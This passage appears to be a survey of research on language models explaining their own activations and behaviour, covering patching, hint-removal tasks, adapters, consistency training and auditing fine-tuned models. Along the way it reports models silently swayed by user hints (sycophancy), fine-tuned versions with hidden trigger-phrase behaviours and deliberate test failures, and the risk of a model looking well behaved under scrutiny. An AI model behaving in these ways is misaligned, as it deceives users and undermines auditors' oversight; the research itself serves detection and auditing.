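Questions about patching concern how the model uses an activation, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know. The main target model for these questions was Qwen3-8B.

Take the prompt "Paris is the capital of", followed by an instruction to reply with France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt or "unknown". The model replies "France". The researchers then:

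1. run the same prompt with "Rome" instead of "Paris" and save the activations at "Rome" in a block of nine neighbouring layers;
2. average the nine activations into one vector v;
3. run the Paris prompt again, with v in place of the activation at "Paris" in all nine layers;
4. record the reply.

If the reply is now "Italy", the training target is "the most likely output would change to Italy". If it is still "France", the target is that the output would remain unchanged from "France". The explainer has to predict this result from the Paris prompt, the vector v, the layers and the position, without being given the word "Rome". In principle, this requires identifying Rome in v, connecting Rome to Italy, and predicting whether a change at that point in the network would still affect the reply.

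An exact match requires the explainer to be right about both whether the output changes and what the resulting output is. The table shows how often each explainer achieved an exact match, and the results for removing a hint from the prompt.

| Target | Explainer | Patching, exact match | Removing a hint, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
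| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 3.2% | 8.1% |

On both tasks, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each explain themselves better than the other model explains them. This is good evidence that the better explainer is not simply the more capable model.

However, the advantage in patching depends little on reading the patched activation. Li and colleagues trained another version of the Qwen explainer without v, so it had no direct evidence that the patch came from Rome. Its exact-match score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, still well above the 54.1% that Llama-3.1-8B achieved with v.

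The advantage probably comes partly from Qwen3-8B's ability to predict its own answers to ordinary questions. In about half the cases, the patch doesn't change the target's answer, so the correct prediction is the target's answer to the unaltered prompt. An explainer that began as a copy of the target can usually produce that answer by responding to the prompt itself, even when the target is wrong. This is a kind of self-knowledge, but it concerns the model's output rather than its internal mechanism.

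An explainer could also score highly just by learning where patches tend to matter. In the raw data, most patches change nothing, while patches at certain positions and layers always change the output. Li and colleagues therefore selected examples so that changed and unchanged outputs were about equally common overall and no combination of position and layer dominated.

This did not balance the outcomes within each combination. In the test data for Llama-3.1-8B, patching the end of the subject (such as "Paris") in the first eight layers changed the output in 449 of 478 cases. Patching words like "is the capital of" in the last eight layers changed it in 22 of 370. A rule could use only the block of layers and whether the patched word belongs to the subject, the relation, the original answer or the other answer options, and predict the more common outcome in the training data. From the published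 counts, this rule would get an F1 score (which combines missed changes and false alarms into a single score out of 100) of about 74 for predicting whether the output changes. Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.5 when explaining itself with v, and 73.9 without it.

So the explainer could be predicting whether a patch changes the output mostly from a general rule about layers and positions. That rule is true and may be useful to an auditor, but it is simple. It cannot predict what the new output will be, so the explainer is doing more than following it. The scores would be easier to interpret if they were reported with the score of such a rule, or if the test contained equal numbers of changed and unchanged outputs for every position and layer.

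### Removing a hint

Li and colleagues took multiple-choice exam questions, added a hint pointing to a random option, such as "Hint: The answer is B," and recorded the target's answers with and without it. The explainer reads the question and the hint, with no inserted vectors, and predicts how the target's answer would change if the hint were removed.

Removing the hint changed Qwen3-8B's answer in about two-thirds of the test cases, but before training the model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases. This resembles the behavior of models that are swayed by a hint but don't mention it in their reasoning. After training, 83.4% of Qwen's predictions were exactly right, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B when predicting Qwen's answers. The advantage for self-explanation is therefore much larger here than in patching.

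This advantage is also easy to explain without any insight into mechanisms. If Qwen3-8B nearly always follows the hint, it can predict the effect of removing the hint by answering the question while ignoring the hint, then comparing its answer with the hint. If its own answer is C and the hint is B, removing the hint changes the answer to C, but if its own answer is also B, nothing changes. Llama-3.1-8B can follow the same procedure, but its own answers don't show which questions Qwen3-8B gets wrong. Li and colleagues point out that this task resembles the one Binder and colleagues used, in which models predicted their own outputs.

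The results for the Llama target fit this explanation. To get enough cases of both kinds, Li and colleagues gave it a weaker hint, which claimed that B was the answer to the previous, unrelated question. Removing this hint changed the answer in only 37% of test cases, so always predicting that the target had followed it would usually be wrong. Llama scored 63.8% at explaining itself, about 20 points below Qwen. Llama is also a worse explainer in general, so the hint may not be the only reason for the gap.

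### Self-access or shared representations

Li and colleagues conclude that all three tasks show privileged access. Their results mostly support this when the comparison is with models from a different family or of a different size, but they don't establish whether the models introspect at all.

In the feature task, the explainer describes a vector that researchers give it as input, rather than inspecting anything happening inside itself. Fine-tuning has also changed its weights, so it is not quite the same model as the target. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not self-explanation "in the strictest sense", and say they find it more useful to explain a fixed, pretrained model. As the explainer changes, the labels also become out of date as descriptions of the explainer itself, a problem that *Introspective Coupling* (2026) investigates. In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues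 say that researchers generally don't count a method as introspective if the explainer is technically a separate model; an explainer fine-tuned from the target is a borderline case.

How well an explainer describes features seems to depend on how similar its activations are to the target's. Li and colleagues ran pairs of models on the same texts and measured the similarity of their activations. On a scale where 100% means identical, Llama-3-8B scored 97%, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 85%, and Qwen3-8B 0.1%. The quality of the descriptions roughly follows this order.

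The experiment with Llama-3.1-70B is stronger evidence because it deliberately changes the similarity. This model's activations are twice as long as the target's, so it needs a table of weights to convert the target's activations to its own size. When the table started with random numbers, the model scored 63.9 on feature labels. Training the table beforehand on unlabeled web text, to convert the target's activations into the larger model's activations for the same text, raised that score to 74.1 and the score on ordinary activations from 12.6 to 33.8. A different model can therefore close most of the gap on feature labels if it starts with a good conversion table.

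Qwen3-8B did not get this help, and its conversion table also started with random numbers. Part of its six-point deficit may therefore come from a poor translation that the researchers could have improved.

In a smaller experiment, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions, described the features of Google's Gemma-2-9B better than Gemma-2-9B itself did. Gemma-2-9B matched its own feature labels with a score of 43.5, compared with 57.1 for the Instruct version and 34.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues suggest that the abilities gained from instruction tuning outweighed the slight loss of similarity to the target model.

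The paper treats similarity between activations as a way of measuring privileged access, not as a rival explanation, and leaves what else contributes to later work. For an auditor, the practical consequence matters more than the name. If similarity is what counts, an outside model could describe features nearly as well as the model itself, given a good enough translation between their representations.

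The patching and hint results are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues compared only models from different families on those tasks. Other studies comparing different families have produced mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether editing a prompt would change their own replies and, separately, each other's. For each model's replies, the other model predicted as well as the model itself.

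Karvonen and colleagues may have found no advantage because their explainers could read the reply they were asked about, while the explainers in the hint experiment saw only the question and the hint. Their comparison is closer to Li's later definition of privileged access, which gives the rival the target's inputs and outputs. They also cite a training method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points with planted hints, but by only two on more general questions.

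*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) likewise found no consistent advantage for models predicting their own behaviour. A stronger Qwen model sometimes predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although one pair of models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, showed an advantage on one task. The paper concludes that the explainer's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is the model being explained.

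*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It studied explanations that models gave without special training, and measured how much each explanation helped another model predict what the explaining model would do on related questions. It then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations helped more for every family tested. For reasoning models, this may be only because they had seen their own chain of thought, but the effect also appeared for Gemma 3 models, which don't produce one. The substitutes always came from other families, so explanations from a closely related model might again have helped just as much.

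### Training only an adapter

Fine-tuning makes the explainer a different model from the target. Pepper and colleagues avoid this in work presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They leave the language model frozen and train only a small adapter, which transforms the vector before it enters the prompt. (A LoRA adapter, by contrast, changes how the model's layers compute.) The simplest useful version is

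f(h) = αh + b,

where the number α stretches or shrinks the vector and b is a fixed vector added to every input. For Llama-3.1-8B, this means training 4,097 numbers. The model then completes a sentence that begins 'The meaning of "…" is', with f(h) in the gap.

They trained adapters on sparse autoencoder features, paired with the usual automatic labels, and on vectors representing about 50,000 Wikipedia topics. They obtained the topic vectors much as Lindsey found his direction for "bread", and had Claude write several descriptions of each topic.

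The adapter greatly improved descriptions of topics it had not seen. A search program used each description to look for the right topic among all 50,000. With six attempts per topic by Llama-3.1-8B, the program ranked the right topic first 94% of the time with an adapter and 1% without. This adapter used a full table of weights, and the simpler version with the single number α reached 79%.

For features, Pepper and colleagues used a test that does not depend on the original labels. A model writes short conversations that fit a description, and the researchers check whether they activate the feature. On Llama-3.3-70B, conversations based on the best adapter's descriptions activated the feature 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the labels it had learned from and 48% for the untrained method. The comparison with the labels is slightly unfair, because the adapter produced six different descriptions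 to choose from, while each feature had only one label. Adding five paraphrases of each label raised the labels' score to 60%.

The feature for event-handling code shows how an adapter can improve on its training data. Its label, "The assistant should complete a code snippet", was shared with 50 other features and activated it 2% of the time. The adapter's description, "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", activated it every time. Pepper and colleagues say they hand-picked this example, but others exist. For 30 of 4,541 test features in Llama-3.1-8B, no version of the label ever activated the feature, while one of the adapter's descriptions did so in all ten attempts.

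The adapter mostly learns what a description should look like. The vector b, which is the same for every input, accounts for about 85% of the reduction in training loss. When the researchers inserted b without an activation, an adapter trained on features produced "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives", and one trained on Wikipedia produced "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". Both sound like real descriptions, so a user could not tell from the text that there was no activation to describe.

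The topic results show that the remaining 15% matters, since b alone could not identify thousands of different topics. But the loss poorly measures how much an explainer has learned about a model's internals. Li and colleagues use the same kind of loss, so some of their explainers' gains over untrained models may also come from learning the expected form of an answer.

The simple adapter has too few parameters to memorise much of its training data. The adapter with a full weight matrix overfitted badly on features, with a loss of 0.64 on its training data but 1.74 on new features. Small adapters also generalised better to other kinds of vector, though still not well: simple adapters trained on features ranked the right Wikipedia topic first only 8% to 9% of the time. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, the best adapter's descriptions activated the feature 39% of the time, which was better than the untrained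 method's 29% but no better than the paraphrased labels.

Pepper and colleagues also trained small LoRA explainers on the same data, and these did about as well as the adapter. They scored 82% on topics with a single attempt, against the adapter's 83%, and 62% on features, against 59%. So changing the model's weights adds little when the task is to describe a vector. These results show that a model can describe its own activations well. Pepper and colleagues argue that a frozen model preserves as much privileged access as possible, but they did not test whether a different model with its own adapter would describe the activations less well.

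The researchers also tested whether the model could describe a fact that it uses but never writes. When asked to complete "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. The researchers took 500 such questions and had the model describe its activation at every layer and at 20 positions, ten times each. With an adapter trained on Wikipedia topics, the missing name appeared in at least one description for 91% of the questions, compared with 56% without an adapter. Simple classifiers trained to identify the missing name found it for 86%.

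An auditor would want to know this kind of thing, and it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. But each question produced 6,400 descriptions, and even where both methods succeeded, only about 4% of the adapter's descriptions contained the name. The researchers could find Plato because they knew to look for him, while an auditor would have to pick him out from thousands of other descriptions, many equally fluent and some made up.

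## Whether explanations follow the model as it changes

Pepper and colleagues kept the language model frozen, so the model that gave the descriptions was the one they described. But fine-tuning a model to explain itself can change the behavior it is learning to explain. Suppose a developer finds that a medical model diagnoses reflux when the user suggests it and an ulcer otherwise, and uses this and thousands of similar findings as training answers. The fine-tuning might also make the model less likely to follow users' suggestions. The training answers would then describe the model as it was before fine-tuning, and a model that reproduced them perfectly would describe itself incorrectly.

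The developer could keep rerunning the experiments during training, but this would be expensive. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Li and two colleagues tested whether this is necessary. They trained models on explanations of their original behaviour and found that the models' explanations often fit their new behaviour better than the original behaviour.

### A hint question before and after training

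The main experiments used Qwen3-8B and the hint task from Li and colleagues, in which a model learns to state how removing a hint from an exam question would change its answer. The researchers call the removable part of the prompt a cue. The table shows what can happen with one question whose hint points to A.

| | Answer with the hint | Answer without it | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
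| Original model | A | B | Removing the hint would change the answer to B |
| Model after training | B | B | Removing the hint would leave the answer at B |

All the training explanations describe the original model, as in the first row. If the trained model has learned only how the original behaved, its explanation will be that the hint matters. If its explanations follow its current behaviour, its explanation will be that the hint makes no difference, even though this was not in any training example.

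The loss has two parts:

L = E[−log p(e | q)] + λ E[KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))].

The first part is the loss that Li and colleagues used, where e is the correct explanation for a question q about the original model. The second part, a regulariser, penalises changes in the model's ordinary answers. For each ordinary prompt x, it uses the KL divergence to compare the probabilities p₀ that the original model gave to the possible answers y with the current probabilities p. The divergence is zero if the two are identical and grows as they differ more. If the original model gave A 90% and B 10%, and the current model gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.37. The number λ sets the weight of the second part.

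The regulariser reduces the change in behaviour but does not eliminate it. By the end of training, the model gave the same answers as the original, both with and without the hint, on about 86% of training questions. Without the regulariser, it did so on about 54%.

They then scored the trained model's explanations twice, against its own current behaviour and against the original model's behaviour. The two scores can differ only because of questions whose correct explanation has changed, like the one in the table. The researchers call it "introspective coupling" when the score against current behaviour is higher.

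### Results on hints, moral judgements and refusals

The researchers tested a separately trained model on each of three tasks. The first used exam questions with hints. The second used stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The cue was an instruction that presented the writer as a third person, and models tend to judge a story more kindly when the user seems to be its author. In the third, the model had to predict whether it would refuse a request, and the cue described the user's role, such as a teacher of adult sex education.

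When the original and current behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. On the hint task as a whole, its explanations were correct about 88% of the time for the current model and 78.5% for the original. With a few examples in the prompt but no training, Qwen3-8B scored only 14% to 18% on the three tasks.

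Refusals were harder partly because the model had to predict a property of a whole written reply instead of one letter. Also, a change of role almost never turned an answer into a refusal in the data, so the model never learned to predict such a switch. An auditor would want to know about these rare cases, but this kind of training teaches a model little about them.

The trained model might simply have become easier to explain. To test this, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B on the trained model's behaviour and explanations. The copy explained the trained model correctly 78.5% of the time, about ten percentage points less often than the trained model explained itself. This is a better test of privileged access than the one Li and colleagues ran on hints, because the two models being compared are very similar and not from different families. The copy even had labels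 describing the trained model's current behaviour, which the trained model never had.

The advantage may still come from the model silently comparing its answers with and without the hint, which could also explain Li and colleagues' results. The model makes this comparison with its current weights, so the result stays up to date however much the weights change. Labels that describe the original model could teach it to make this comparison, as long as they are mostly right.

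### Shared activations

The researchers used activation patching to look for signs of such a procedure. They chose pairs of exam questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to one question but not the other. They copied activations from one question to the other, one layer and token position at a time, both while the model was answering the question and while it was explaining how the hint affected its answer. For each position, they measured how far the patch moved the output towards the other question's output, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (all the way).

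Patches that changed the answer also tended to change the explanation. The correlation was 0.89 for the model trained with the regulariser, 0.53 for the one trained without it and 0.20 for the original model. So the trained model probably uses some of the same activations to answer and to explain, which would help account for its explanations changing along with the model.

This evidence covers only the answer with the hint, though a correct explanation must also give the answer without it. When the researchers repeated the analysis for that answer, the effects were at most about half as large. The correlation appeared when they patched from a question where the hint mattered to one where it didn't, but not the other way round. They cannot explain the difference. They also note that this version is noisier because the two prompts no longer share the patched tokens.

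### How closely the labels must match

Without the regulariser, the model's explanations instead fit the original model better than the current one. A small λ of about 0.005 was enough to prevent this. The researchers suspected that the outcome depends on how often the training explanations agree with the model's current behaviour, not on how close the model stays to the original.

To separate the two, the researchers generated new labels at every step of training. They made a chosen share of the labels match the model's current behaviour and deliberately made the rest wrong. The explanations followed current behaviour when at least 70% of the labels were right. At 60% or less, the model explained both itself and the original poorly. The trained models' behaviour matched the original's only about half the time at every setting, so closeness to the original could not explain the difference.

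The labels can come from another company's model. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct behaves, while the regulariser kept its answers close to the original Qwen's. The resulting explanations fit the trained model better than they fit the original Qwen or Llama, though their accuracy for the trained model fell from 88% to 69%. A developer might therefore reuse one set of labels for several models, with some loss of accuracy.

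This result doesn't fit well with a threshold of 70%, because the correct explanations for Qwen and Llama agree on only 53% of the questions. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, may explain the conflict. The researchers used five times their usual rate to find the threshold, because wrong labels did too little damage at the usual rate for a threshold to appear. The 70% threshold is therefore specific to one model, one task and one training set-up.

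Other results contradict the hypothesis more directly. In a comparison of six learning rates, higher rates moved the model further from the original, and so from its labels. If agreement with the labels were what mattered, the explanations should then have stopped following current behaviour. Instead, their advantage for the current model grew from none at the lowest rate. The researchers present this as evidence against their account and suggest that several factors interact.

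A larger advantage isn't necessarily better for users, who need explanations that are correct for the model they are using, whether or not those explanations also fit an earlier version. As the learning rate rose, explanations of both models became less accurate, and the advantage grew only because explanations of the original model got worse faster.

Whether explanations follow the model also depends on the type of fine-tuning. With LoRA adapters of width 80 or less, the explanations fit the current model no better than the original model. They began to fit the current model better at width 96, and the gap grew up to width 256, the largest tested. Narrow adapters still changed the model's behaviour, though less than full fine-tuning did, so a developer who uses one to save money could end up with outdated explanations. With full fine-tuning or a wide adapter, the effect on the hint task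 also appeared in four other models, including Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

### Behaviour learned from other training

So far, the behaviour had changed only as a side effect of training on explanations. Companies also change models' behaviour deliberately, for example to make them friendlier or safer. Binder and colleagues had already used synthetic tasks to study whether self-predictions keep up with such changes.

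To give Qwen3-8B behaviour it couldn't have had before, the researchers invented exam questions in nonsense language, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen". They trained the model on answers to some of these questions and, at the same time, on explanations for ordinary exam questions, but never on explanations for nonsense ones. It still explained its answers correctly for 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had trained on and 79.8% of new ones. A model trained on the ordinary explanations alone performed at chance when explaining these answers.

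The result for new questions is a little odd because these questions have no correct answers. The trained model spreads its answers almost evenly over the four options when there is no hint, and always follows the hint when there is one. Its explanations are right when they name the arbitrary option it would have picked without the hint. The result fits the idea that the model silently works out its answers, since it had no fact about the question to recall.

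The researchers then mixed explanation training with more realistic data. They added either ordinary conversations or unusually warm replies (which make models more sycophantic) to the training on hints, and either web text or blunt refusals of harmful requests to the training on refusals. The models' behaviour changed in all four cases, and their explanations again fit their current behaviour better than their original behaviour. Each model also explained its own behaviour better than a version trained without the extra data could explain it, so the models had not merely learned to explain behaviour that stayed the same.

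If this holds more widely, a developer could ask a model during training whether it had become more sycophantic, without collecting new labels. The conference abstract of *Introspective Coupling* concludes that developers do not need to keep refreshing the explanations. This was true in the successful set-ups, but the results with narrow adapters show that a developer would still have to check whether the explanations follow the model.

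The experiments only partly answer Marks's objection that later training may break the reporting mechanism, because the explanation training always ran alongside the other training and could repair any damage as it occurred. A hospital that buys a self-explaining model and then fine-tunes it on its own records would probably have no explanation data to mix in.

The researchers also tested two of the models on general benchmarks, which bears on Li's uncertainty about whether such training makes a model worse at other things. The model trained on hints and ordinary conversations lost at most about two points on any benchmark and gained on some. The model trained on refusals and web text lost about five points on school mathematics and almost seven on a test of truthfulness. The researchers didn't compare it with a model trained on the web text alone, so the explanation training may not have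 caused these losses.

A bigger limitation is that each model learned to answer one kind of question about one kind of cue, and the question always identified the cue. Anthropic reports that models trained to predict how edits to a prompt would change their behaviour could also do so in settings left out of the training, which gives some reason to expect broader results. However, that result concerns new kinds of question, not changed models. Nobody has run the corresponding test on descriptions of features or predictions about patching, where silently answering the question would help much less.

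### Making behaviour conform to explanations

Everything so far concerns explanations that follow behaviour. Li's causality condition also requires behaviour to follow explanations, so that a developer could correct a model by correcting what it says about itself. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a training objective that covers both directions.

Ordinary training scores each answer separately. Pres and colleagues add a consistency function φ that scores several prompts and answers together, for example 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not. In one version, training chooses the weights θ that maximise

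S(θ) + λ E[φ(x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ)],

where S(θ) is an ordinary score for separate answers and λ sets the importance of consistency.

Suppose the medical model diagnoses reflux when the user suggests it and an ulcer when the user suggests nothing. It also claims that suggestions don't affect its diagnoses. The three answers contradict one another, so φ is −1. Training could raise φ to 0 in several ways:

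- The model could admit that the suggestion influences it. Its explanation is now correct, but it is still sycophantic.
- It could diagnose an ulcer in both cases, which makes its claim true.
- It could diagnose reflux in both cases. Its claim is true again, but if the patient has an ulcer, the model is now wrong with or without the suggestion.

The function φ gives all three the same score. Pres and colleagues call the first self-description, because the description changes to match the behaviour. They call the other two self-alignment, because the behaviour changes to match the description. A developer can choose which of the two changes by holding the other fixed during training.

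The term S(θ) is meant to rule out bad solutions like the last one. Pres and colleagues also worry that a model could avoid contradicting itself by giving only cautious, unhelpful answers. They therefore recommend combining consistency with either ordinary training that rewards helpful, specific answers or a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour, like the regulariser in the hint experiments. But rewarding correct diagnoses requires someone to know them, and staying close to the earlier model preserves whatever was wrong with it.

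Developers already use one form of self-alignment, in which a model grades its own summaries and is then trained to make the high-graded ones more likely. But a grade evaluates the summary without explaining how the model wrote it. Pres and colleagues note that models' self-descriptions often include good traits the models don't show in practice, and suggest training models to behave as they claim. Their position paper reports no experiment of this kind.

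### Training a chain of thought that predicts behaviour

The most developed test of the consistency idea works on the chain of thought. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that lets another model predict what the first would do in a slightly different situation. With hints, the training works as follows:

1. The model answers a two-option question with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and again without it.
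2. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and the answer from the first case and predicts the answer without the hint.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the original version of the model rewrites the reasoning to state whether the hint mattered. It gets up to ten attempts to make the simulator's prediction correct.
4. Training makes the reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely and the reasoning that misled the simulator less likely.

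In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and the prompt adds that the user thinks it wasn't. Without that opinion, gpt-oss-120b answers that it was wrong. With it, the model agrees with the user, both before and after training. Before training, the model mentioned the opinion in its reasoning but justified its answer by calling the offence minor. After training, it argued in its reasoning that eating the donut was wrong, then stated that it would adjust its response to the user's perspective.

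Hase and Potts intentionally change a model's explanations to match its behaviour, rather than its behaviour to match its explanations. They reward the model for admitting that a hint influenced it, and don't penalise it for being influenced.

The success score is the square root of r(1 − f), where r is the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects and f is the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly flags. A simulator that never flags an answer scores zero, even if hints rarely influence answers. On four sets of questions, training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 31 to 48 points out of 100. On the set that tests whether one sentence follows from another, the detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. When the simulator saw only the answers, its score did not improve, so the improvement came from the reasoning.

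The improvement carried over to hints left out of training and to other subjects. The table shows scores for gpt-oss-20b, which was trained only on the first kind of question.

| Questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| General exam questions | 51.0 | 79.1 |
| Science questions | 54.7 | 89.8 |
| Everyday moral judgements | 35.8 | 63.6 |
| Medical board exams | 24.7 | 71.8 |

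The medical result is encouraging for a hospital mainly concerned about hints that push a model towards an answer. Hints that argue against an answer were much harder. Qwen3-235B learned the training examples of these hints perfectly but didn't apply what it learned to new questions. Its score rose only from 53 to 57, compared with 34 to 72 for hints in favour of an answer.

Training also helped little when the second question differed from the first in a more general way, for instance by asking about the least likely outcome instead of the most likely. On two of the four sets of questions, the simulator's predictions improved just as they would have without the reasoning, because the model's answers had become easier to predict. On general exam questions, the predictions didn't improve at all.

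Another experiment, by Hase and Potts, suggests why. They put the hint only in the second question, so the model had to describe in advance how a hint would affect it. The first question didn't indicate which hint would come, and the model's guesses were random. A visible hint identifies what the model has to explain, but a doctor who asks why a model chose reflux as the diagnosis may be interested in any of many details in the patient's notes.

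### Predictability and control

Pres and colleagues expect consistent models to be more predictable and easier to audit, and suggest that explainable models may also be easier to control. The experiments support the predictability claim for planted hints, but the gains elsewhere are small. Hase and Potts's tests on moral and legal questions also show that a model can become more predictable without explaining itself any better.

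There is much less support for the claim about control. A researcher could test it by training a sycophantic model to say that it ignores suggestions, and nothing else, then measuring whether it follows them less often. The experiment without the regulariser comes close to this. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on accurate descriptions of its behaviour and put no other constraint on what it did. If behaviour followed explanations, it should have stayed as described. Instead, it changed considerably, mostly in the answers with hints, and the explanations still fit the original model better than the retrained one. So training on explanations can affect behaviour, but in this case it did not make the behaviour match the explanations.

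Training a model to explain itself can also make its behaviour worse. Hase and Potts give extra weight to examples in which the reasoning helps the simulator, and these are mostly cases where the hint swayed the model. Each such example contains both an honest admission and the hinted answer, so training encourages both. They found that too much weight can make a model follow hints more often. They chose a weight that kept the rate roughly constant in large models, and report that a lower weight can make the reasoning more informative while reducing the influence of hints. A developer would therefore need to measure sycophancy directly, because honest explanations don't show that it has fallen.

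Training a model to be consistent can reinforce bad behaviour even when no explanations are involved. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods that train models to give similar outputs to related inputs or across repeated samples. They applied them to 108 models that had learned to misbehave through fine-tuning. The methods generally reduced both the exploitation of flaws in a scoring system and the broad misbehaviour that can follow from narrow training on bad examples, but they increased sycophancy. The study did not test whether behaviour follows a self-description, but it shows that a model's existing behaviour matters when the model supplies its own training signal.

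The same could happen with self-descriptions. If the medical model describes itself as respecting the patient's own view of the illness, training it to match this description could make it more sycophantic. Human raters might not notice, because the description sounds considerate. Pres and colleagues warn that plausible explanations easily persuade people, and they advise against treating human feedback as the standard for consistency. They also acknowledge that a model could become coherent while following an unsafe policy, such as trying to look well behaved under scrutiny.

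An explanation can also pass every consistency test and still give the wrong cause. Suppose the medical model reports that it followed the user's suggestion of reflux, and deleting the suggestion changes the diagnosis. The model might actually give that diagnosis whenever the word "reflux" appears in the prompt, even in a sentence that rules it out. Deleting the suggestion also removes the word, so the test can't distinguish the two explanations. Training on the result would then make the model give the wrong one more consistently. A developer could catch this with prompts that contain the word without the suggestion, but only after thinking of that possibility.

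## Reporting behaviours learned in fine-tuning

A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records may change more than it meant to. The model might defer to patients' guesses more often, or refuse fewer dangerous requests, and the hospital wouldn't know which change to look for. Most of the explanations described so far were answers to questions about something specific, such as a hint or an activation. The hospital needs to ask a more open question, such as whether the model has learned any unusual behaviours.

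An auditor who wants to know what a model learned in fine-tuning could read the training data, but there may be too much of it, and people who download a fine-tuned model often never see the data. Safety tests are expensive to repeat for every version and mostly find problems that someone thought to test for. A developer may also have hidden a behaviour on purpose, for instance by training the model to show it only after a secret phrase. If the model could describe what it had learned, the auditor would at least know where to look first.

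### Self-descriptions without special training

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour and found that the models could sometimes describe it without being trained to. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the work in the same three settings. One model learned to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. Another learned to write code with security flaws. A third learned to play a game in which it had to get the other person to say a secret word, such as "ring", without saying it first.

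The researchers then asked the models about themselves, with questions like "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The gambling model's answers matched its training every time, and the coding model's did 82% of the time. In the game, the figures were 72% for one secret word and 68% for another.

A very small change to the model can produce this effect. When Bozoukov and colleagues trained only a rank-1 LoRA adapter in a single layer, the figures were 100% for gambling, 85% for code, and 66% and 56% for the two words. Adding one fixed vector to the activations, without an adapter, worked about as well.

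That suggests a deflating explanation. If fine-tuning mostly adds a vector that pushes the model towards risk, the same push could make it choose the gamble and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. The answer would be accurate and would depend on the fine-tuning, but the model need not have registered anything about its own behaviour. This is close to Lindsey's example of the model stimulated to say "love". It also fits the finding that the vectors for gambling and for insecure code are almost unrelated, and that using either in the other setting produced the right self-description only 10% to 22% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the models may be adopting separate "self-aware personas" for separate subjects.

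An auditor could accept this explanation, since a push that affects the model's answer is still informative. The bigger problem is that many of the questions name the behaviour, and an auditor who asks "Do you write secure or insecure code?" already suspects the code.

### Training an adapter to describe a weight change

Asking a model directly about a hidden behaviour works poorly. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 versions of a model, each with a favourite topic that appeared only after a secret trigger phrase. One version, when asked whether language models are smart, compared them to star basketball players if the trigger was present and answered normally otherwise. The researchers asked each version what topic it had been trained on and had another model guess the topic from the reply. The guesses scored an average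 of 1.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. Asking twenty questions instead of one raised the average only to 1.38.

So Goel and colleagues trained the models to answer. Call the original model M and the weight change in the i-th version Δᵢ. They trained a single LoRA adapter A, which they attached to every version in turn, to minimise

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p( yᵢ | q ; M + Δᵢ + A ),

where q is the question and yᵢ the correct topic for that version. The researchers know yᵢ because they chose the topic first and then built a model to match. This avoids the rough labels that limit work on features.

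The formula also avoids a problem that Singh and colleagues found in other experiments, where the input revealed the answer. The question and the adapter are the same for every version, and only the weight change differs. Correct answers, such as "basketball" for one version and "Harry Potter" for another, must therefore depend on what each version learned.

On 100 topics left out of training, the adapter scored 4.76. This is comparable to the score from asking 20 questions with the trigger phrase supplied, though an auditor wouldn't have that phrase. The adapter still scored above 4.5 on kinds of trigger absent from its training. It was trained only on weight changes of width 1, but it also worked on wider ones and, to varying degrees, on models in which every weight had changed.

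In a second test, Goel and colleagues trained each of 8,860 versions of a model on 100 invented news stories about one event, such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver, without showing it the headline the stories were based on. An adapter trained on most of these versions could recover the headline for the rest. It did better than having each version write a story and another model summarise it, because the summary included details invented in the story.

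But Goel and colleagues call an adapter trained for one setting "essentially useless" in the other. Each adapter had learned to answer one fixed question about one kind of change. This limits their use in auditing, where most of the work is discovering that a model has a hidden favourite topic at all. Goel and colleagues suspected that training on more varied changes would help.

### One adapter for many kinds of behaviour

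In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this on a larger scale. For their main experiments, they built 682 fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in eight categories, including role-play, hidden triggers and deliberate failure on tests. One version mentions tidal pools whatever the subject, another always recommends the cheapest home, and another adds mistakes when asked to fix spelling.

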